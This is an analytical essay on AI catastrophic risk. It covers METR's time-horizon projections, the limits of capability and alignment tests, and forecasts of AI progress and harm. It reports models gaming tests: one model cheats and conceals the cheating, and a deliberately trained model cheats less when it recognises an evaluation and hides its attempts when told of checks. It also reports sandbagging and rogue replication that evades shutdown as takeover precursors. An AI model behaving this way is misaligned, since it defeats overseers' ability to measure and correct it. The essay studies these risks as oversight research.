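AI most clearly affects the odds of an attack by adding to the attacker's skill, and it helps hackers far more than novice biologists. This is because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, while a novice biologist must still do the lab work that a chatbot describes. More automated laboratories could narrow this gap, and Hong and colleagues say their results do not cover models connected to such tools.

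Materials are a much larger obstacle in biology. The trial provided a stocked laboratory, so its results don't show whether AI helps people obtain one. Participants with AI asked for their first supplies sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. In a cyberattack, the equivalent obstacle is getting into the network, and AISI's simulation also provided that access in advance. AI can plausibly help with this step, because Astra has found several flaws that no one else had found, and such a flaw may offer a way in.

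Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a copy of AISI's own research platform for weaknesses. The staff found and repaired several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Defenders also get access to leading closed models before everyone else can use an open equivalent. But they have to find and repair many weaknesses, while an attacker may need only one. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that Black October had strained the teams who respond to attacks. Biological defence is slower still, because nobody can deliver a vaccine to every household overnight, as a software company can deliver a repair.

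The two fields also differ in how much harm a successful attack could do. A cyberattack could plausibly exceed the Belfer Center's threshold of $1 billion in damage, and one on hospitals or power supplies could kill many people. But no test so far comes close to showing that current models could help someone kill a large share of humanity through a cyberattack. A pathogen might kill that many, because it can spread from person to person without further action by the attacker. The only large trial of AI help with that kind of attack tested beginners using models that are now more than a year old.

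## Whether tests of today's systems can limit the risk from the next ones

Even tests much faster than the laboratory trial soon go out of date, because testers need weeks to study a model, and its developer may be using a stronger one by the time they publish. A finding that a model is safe is therefore much more useful if it also applies to models developed over the next few months.

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and concluded that neither this model nor the ones OpenAI was likely to develop in the next six months posed much risk of an AI takeover. Those six months are over, so we can compare METR's conclusion with what happened.

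### How METR projected six months ahead

METR focused on two abilities that it regards as precursors to a takeover. One is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with working without AI, or otherwise setting off very rapid progress. The other is rogue replication, in which agents get and keep the resources they need to run independently, and evade attempts to shut them down. METR reasoned that the risk of takeover from OpenAI's models would be low if they were unlikely to gain either ability within six months.

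METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then estimated how far OpenAI might get by April 2026:

1. It resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models and a slightly different horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It extended each sample into the future as if the model had existed 60 days earlier, since OpenAI might have had equally capable models in internal use before the release.
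3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the results, so that only one sample in 40 gave a longer horizon.

The result for April was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed most other reasonable methods of calculation would give less than 20 hours, and it based its conclusion on that figure.

A rough calculation shows how cautious this was. April was about five months away, and the head start adds two, for a total of about seven months. Over that time, the horizon would grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5.4 hours if it doubled every seven months, as it had over the longer record, or to about nine hours at the more recent rate of one doubling every four months. To reach 13 hours 25 minutes, it would have to double about every three months.

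METR then argued that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of both precursors. Such an agent would fail about half the time on software projects that take an expert 20 hours, and would succeed four times in five only on tasks about a quarter as long. Agents also did worse in messy real situations than in tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

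If people must still spend a fraction r of the original working time checking the AI's work, research can go at most 1/r times as fast. METR thought that reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail would take more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents reliable enough to work with very little review. Rogue replication would also require very reliable agents, because fraud investigators and police might be trying to stop them.

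Some of this relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. For example, the company told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities and had shared any technique known to improve its performance drastically. METR also left out misuse, the model's alignment, and most forms of sabotage inside AI companies.

### What happened by April 2026

METR's later readings passed 13 hours 25 minutes within the period. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives these values:

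| Model | Developer | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 |

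METR described the reading for Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". This is not a clean test of METR's projection, though it looks like a failure, because METR had projected OpenAI's progress from the growth of OpenAI's own models. Both OpenAI models in the table stayed below half the bound, but that check is incomplete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5.5 without a reading, and the bound was also supposed to cover OpenAI's unreleased models. A bound for one company is also less informative about the best model from several companies. If four companies each had an independent 2.5% chance of exceeding it, there would be an almost 10% chance that at least one did.

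METR had also revised its tasks in January, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% (METR, 2026). If other models' scores had risen by the same proportion, 13 hours 25 minutes on the old tasks would correspond to nearly 21 hours on the new ones, and Mythos Preview would be within the bound. The intervals are also so wide that Mythos Preview's true horizon could be nine hours or 50.

METR's conclusion about risk held up better than the horizon it projected. In the spring, METR judged that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. In August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed that AI was accelerating AI progress but had not yet doubled its pace, which makes a tenfold speed-up of research in the spring look unlikely. The conclusion held up largely because METR had left a wide margin between the projected horizon and the abilities it thought a takeover would need. This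 is only weak confirmation, because even if the true chance of reaching either precursor had been 5%, neither would have been reached 19 times in 20.

The margin was also much smaller by the end of the period. If the horizon doubled every four months from Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours, it would reach about 49 hours by October, even without an allowance for uncertainty or a head start. METR would have needed a new argument for why a horizon so far above 20 hours was still safe. In June, METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it offered no bound for the following six months.

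The choice of precursors matters too. The July attack on Hugging Face came after the period had ended, but the agents needed neither precursor to carry it out, so the same attack in March would not have contradicted METR's conclusion.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can put an upper limit on a model's abilities only if the model fails enough of it. In late 2025, METR noted that the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them.

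METR estimated the longest horizon it could measure by imagining an agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that METR suspected were faulty. The projection of 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore close to the limit of what METR could measure with confidence.

METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A simplified version of the curve is

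p = 1 / (1 + t/H)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and H is the 50% horizon. A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 67% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would complete 80%. METR's revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all of them took exactly eight hours, the weaker model would complete about 21 and the stronger about 25. A doubling of the horizon would then come down to four tasks, and a few faulty or unusually easy ones could hide it.

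The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. According to Metavert, only five of the set's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating made the result for GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to interpret. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The choice mattered far less in November, when counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success raised its horizon by a factor of about 1.4, compared with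 about 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible best guess, but the reasoning is partly circular, because METR had used its measurement in November to check that the model was on trend, and in June it had to use the trend to make up for a measurement it could not trust.

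Longer tasks would help, and METR has been building them. But measuring a 100-hour horizon would require many tasks that each take a skilled person two and a half working weeks, preferably with several people timed on each. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the tasks would have to become eight times as long every year.

### Models that recognise tests

An upper limit on ability is also valid only if the model tried its best in the tests. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise a METR task. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that it had considered this. But if the model considered sandbagging in 4% of its runs, there would be roughly a one in 27 chance that reviewers would find no sign of it in 81 transcripts,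 even if they missed nothing. METR acknowledged that it might not find direct evidence if the model was sandbagging.

METR's better argument was that the model was too unreliable to mislead METR in a sophisticated way. METR thought it unlikely that the model's 80% time horizon exceeded two hours, and cited evidence that leading agents were bad at hiding complicated reasoning from monitors. So METR relied on one weakness of the model to trust tests that showed its other weaknesses. This argument gets weaker as models improve. Metavert gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours.

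Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable than tests of ability, because a badly disposed model only has to behave well while someone is watching. Mowshowitz describes an experiment on this from Anthropic's August report, in which the company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward and gave it a coding test called ImpossibleCode. The model cheated significantly less when researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that they wanted it not to cheat. When they said they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide its attempts. The experiment shows that a model with a bad disposition can pass a test for that disposition by recognising the test. It does not show that Anthropic's ordinary models have these tendencies, because the company created them in this model on purpose.

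Anthropic argues that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if a model is dangerously misaligned. That last case matters most, because such a model would have the most to gain from behaving well under observation.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing it, which suggests that the company would also notice more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

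METR thinks this worry could still be refuted, even though both misbehaviour and good behaviour can count as grounds for concern. In its view, other evidence could distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, but outsiders cannot get that evidence by testing a finished model. With deep access to the company's internal systems, they could check whether the company had penalised suspicious reasoning during training, which may teach a model to stop writing such thoughts down.

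### Breaks in the trend

METR stated openly that its projection assumed no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power. The 97.5th percentile therefore measured uncertainty about how fast the trend was rising, and left out the chance that the trend would break. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a break within the period, and a break would push the horizon past the bound half the time. The chance of exceeding the bound would then be

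0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.25%

which is almost three times the 2.5% that the percentile suggests. Most of the risk would come from the possibility that METR had set aside.

A forecast for a related measure proved wrong within months. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers tasks that models do without writing out a chain of thought, the text that safety monitors depend heavily on reading. The time horizon for such tasks had doubled about once a year since 2019 and was roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers predicted that it could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

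OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, the horizon would have risen from three minutes to only about four. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the ceiling of this test too, but even eight minutes, the bottom of the wider range, is about twice what the trend would give.

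Capabilities can break from the trend even if AI systems don't do the research. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview was several months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's general index of capability, and the company does not believe that AI automation caused the jump.

But automated research could itself break the trend, so METR's assumption is least reliable for one of the two dangers it was trying to rule out. METR can reply that agents should become visibly useful in research well before they speed it up tenfold, which would warn testers. That is plausible, but testers would get the warning only if someone measured how much of the research AI can do. In early 2026, Anthropic was measuring this partly by asking its staff.

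### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because the model could not replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that this evidence was inadequate.

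The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability participants could choose was "<50% chance". Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one employee had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no.

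Even 16 clear answers would have established little. Anthropic could have reported the same result if every employee had privately put the chance at 45%, because all of them would have picked the lowest option. METR recommended a larger sample and an option such as "<1% chance". It also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers, because it said the survey was a main input for ruling a high risk level in or out. METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because its earlier trials with programmers had shown how hard that is.

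METR disputed the reasoning as well as the data. It argued that progress could accelerate enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a new model has no such record of use before its release. When METR sent Anthropic the review in late April, the company had already announced Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover.

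By August, Anthropic had better but less comforting evidence. Axios reports that the company saw signs that its models' ability to conduct automated research was improving faster. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now uses a test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems the company has already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the internal Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. But on the company's general index, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead, so the size of the latest improvement depends greatly on the test.

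CoBench has room for scores to rise, which makes it more useful than a set of answers below 50%. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, and a model might do it well while being bad at deciding what to study. Staff opinion also seems to have moved, as Mowshowitz writes that substantial numbers of engineers have started to say the company could potentially replace junior employees fully within several months. The February survey was much less reassuring about the following nine months than about the following three.

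### Anthropic's statement about future models

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, says that its assessment relies heavily on how the model tends to behave, which is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, the later stage of training. The findings therefore do not automatically apply even to a similar successor. Anthropic also gave less weight than before to its good experience with earlier models, because the step up from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases.

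Anthropic wrote that it would probably rate a much more capable model with similar tendencies as riskier than Mythos Preview. It saw no fundamental barrier to improving safeguards fast enough at current and near-future levels of capability, but called success "far from guaranteed". While developing Mythos Preview, it also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

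Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, publicly objected to the first version, published on 7 April. He took Anthropic to be claiming that it had an achievable path to keeping risk low, and he did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had one if AI advanced as fast as the company expected. Specifically, he saw no path with more than a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk from Anthropic below 2%, as a reasonable evaluator would assess it in advance. He thought the company would probably avoid causing an existential catastrophe but would impose quite a bit of risk. He believed that many Anthropic employees did not think such a path existed either, and he wanted the company to say nothing on the subject if it was unwilling to be more accurate.

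Anthropic replied that it had meant only the specific alignment failures found in Mythos Preview, and corrected the document on 10 April. In the new text, Anthropic claims "an achievable path to significant improvement" for at least those failures.

The corrected claim is easier to defend, but it places hardly any limit on future risk. Risk can remain high even after a large improvement, and the next model's most important failures may be ones Mythos Preview did not have. Greenblatt's figures are personal judgements, and Anthropic gives no number for "low", so part of the dispute may be about what the word means. In August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic again rated the misalignment risk only from models that already existed, including Model 2. He would have liked the company to also assess the risk from future models and explain what it would need to do about it.

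## What forecasts for the next one to five years can tell us

Tests of current models go out of date so quickly that anyone planning more than a few months ahead has to rely on forecasts of how fast AI will improve. A forecast is a spread of probability over many dates, but news reports often give only its median, the date by which the forecaster sees an even chance of the event.

Two forecasters can both give 2035 as their median for some dangerous ability, while one sees a 3% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 and the other sees a 25% chance. That difference would not appear in a headline that gave only the medians, but it matters far more than the shared median to anyone who needs two years to prepare.

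In the international report, Bengio and colleagues say that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop because data or energy run short, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems speed up AI research. This range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it rules out very little.

### Dates that refer to different things

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares how several groups define what they are predicting. In a survey in April and May 2026, LEAP's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform professionals in the top tenth of their field at almost all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The *State of AI Report 2026*,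 an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in October that AGI would arrive in 2027 but did not define it. Lee asks how anyone will score that prediction in a year's time.

Also in October, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that AGI was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* notes that as recently as December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away.

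The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines two of its milestones by what an AI company would choose. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes an "Automated Coder" as an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A third milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", is an AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually every task. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest forecast dates.

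The largest survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, discusses this survey and Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.

| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
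|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, in Lee | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
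| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | By early 2026 | AGI, by set tests of capability | About five years from 2025 |
| AI Impacts, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP, in Lee | April to May 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, in Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

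Much of this spread comes from definitions. The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Even with a fixed definition, asking the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

But LEAP and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how fast AI will advance, and definitions cannot explain that gap. The AI Futures authors see a 35% to 65% chance that an AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, while LEAP's median expert does not expect even a less capable system until 2050. The AI that the AI Futures authors describe would easily meet LEAP's standard of skill, and LEAP's cost limit is unlikely to add 20 years to the forecast. LEAP's panel answered before the events of the summer and autumn, however, so its median may have moved since.

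### How one report moved the forecasts

Forecasts of this kind can change within weeks. In January, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder, and by April it was mid-2028. The change was partly a judgement. He had thought that such a system would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. If horizons double every four months, that revision alone moves the date forward by about six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and acknowledged that it is unclear what time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder.

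At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November the whole group expected one in 2027. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Their main measurement was an internal index combining scores on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

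The estimated speedup depends a good deal on method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. That lower figure might mean the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep.

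METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would risk showing others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement for a very important estimate.

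Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Their own model was less than three months old, and even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company.

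In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks anyone who sees no real chance of superintelligence that year is mistaken, but worries that some people now expect it.

METR was less worried about the immediate danger than these dates might suggest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, it agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, though it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

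### The feedback loop and what slows it

The largest source of uncertainty is the loop that Christiano fears, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it takes a very large increase in research work to double the pace of progress:

1. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the two normally contribute equally and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures, Cotra uses two to three times.
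2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so after several months of rapid progress the figure might need to be about ten.

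Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This matches Cotra's estimate, but the staff figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR itself doubts that people can judge such gains well.

The same steps show what slows the loop down. A tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress, and sustaining the faster pace takes ever more labour. Whether the loop strengthens or fades depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before it. Suppose AI systems are doing the research, and the efficiency of training methods takes 12 months to double:

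| Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 40 months |
| The same | 60 months |
| 20% longer | 89 months |

If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, so the process would continue until it reached a physical or practical limit. If each takes 20% longer, progress gradually slows down. A modest difference in a quantity that is hard to measure therefore determines whether progress explodes or slows. We can't tell from one fast year which is coming, because a company that adopts much better tools might speed up once in either case. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation and it was not confident in its assessment.

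AI may also deserve less of the credit than METR gave it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but companies use separate computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. In one model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

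labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. If so, the loop depends heavily on how quickly the company can get more chips, and better software does much less to speed that up.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam questions how well benchmarks reflect real research. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's because he allows for vague instructions and faulty tools. Even so, extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths more than 30 times as long as his estimates.

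These findings don't contradict METR's. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which it can do by completing many short tasks. But a system that is reliable for only 16 minutes at a time is far from replacing the person who assigns those tasks. Naam's data therefore cast much more doubt on the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in early 2027 than on the claim that research has already become faster. That doubt will shrink quickly if the length of the real tasks AI handles starts growing as fast as benchmark scores, but Naam reports that it grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October.

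### The record so far

Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, scored his own and other people's predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table combines several of his results with Naam's comparison.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
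| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
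| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, but awaiting formal validation |
| Length of task that AI can complete alone | Months by late 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About 16 minutes of real work at OpenAI, on Naam's estimate |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. Todd found that AI experts did somewhat better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when company leaders promised something in six months, it tended to happen in six to 18 months.

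*AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion, but it greatly overestimated the length of task that AI could handle. Naam's comparison of task lengths is a little unfair, since the forecasters were using a scale like METR's and knew that real work might be harder. But even on METR's scale, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours, far short of the months forecast. The forecasters themselves estimate that, overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

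These misses are related. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell between the slower and faster trends. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low together. If progress slowed, many of today's forecasts would be too high together.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A good record of forecasting benchmarks would therefore not make someone a good judge of when AI will cause harm, because harm also depends on how people use AI and how well they defend themselves.

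### Forecasts of harm

In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of a major AI-driven harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the general public. If such an event happens by 2050, both experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

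The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. "Rapid" means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The estimate for rapid progress is therefore the relevant one for readers who find the AI Futures dates convincing. It is still far below Christiano's 15% chance of an irreversible loss of control within three years, though the outcome he describes need not involve any deaths.

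The Delphi study gives much higher figures. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to divide the probability among the five levels of severity for each of 24 risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest average, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The averages for five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that everyone would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

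The Delphi study's results are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. Its financial threshold is the same as LEAP's, and its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. Yet its average for one risk is 21.5%, which exceeds the 16% that LEAP's answers imply for all kinds of AI-driven events combined by 2031. If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance that at least one became catastrophic would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the total would be lower, but it could not be below the 21.5% for that one risk.

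Several differences in design push the Delphi figures up. LEAP's question is about an event, while the Delphi study also covers gradual damage, such as rising inequality, and harms that are hard to price, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The Delphi study also reports means, while LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the mean is almost 11% but the median is 2%. Finally, Delphi respondents have to divide their probability among five categories, and they may put some in each, including the worst.

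Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated to how often such events occur. They also say that small changes in the severity scale could move individual risks above or below the 10% line. The study is therefore more useful for showing which risks worry experts most than for estimating the chance of a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's questions are easier to score, but its forecasters have no record of forecasting AI catastrophes either.

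### Whether unreliable numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, and the problem with the harm surveys supports their argument. A weather forecaster who says 10% hundreds of times can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days, but nobody can check forecasts of the end of civilisation this way. Sarma and colleagues, who favour using forecasts, acknowledge that even the simpler field of AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against.

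The usual reply is that a decision about whether to act on a risk relies on a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of an AI disaster that costs $100 billion. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 2%, because half of 2% of $100 billion is $1 billion. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance were no higher than 2%, even if its reason is that nobody can estimate the chance.

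This reply shows that a government can't avoid making the judgement, but it doesn't improve anyone's estimate. If informed people put the yearly chance anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation can't settle the decision, which depends on who is right. LEAP's 16% wouldn't settle it either, because its definition of a major harm event includes an accident that kills 50 people and does little other damage.

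The objection applies most strongly to treating any single probability of catastrophe as a measurement. It applies less to forecasts of specific capabilities, because we can check them within a year or two. Comparing estimates from the same people can also be informative. LEAP's experts might be wrong about both 0.08% and 1%, but they clearly think faster progress makes a catastrophe much more likely.

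Sarma and colleagues suggest using AGI forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, for example, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also recommend conditional questions, because an official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular decision would change that chance.

### What the two camps said would move them

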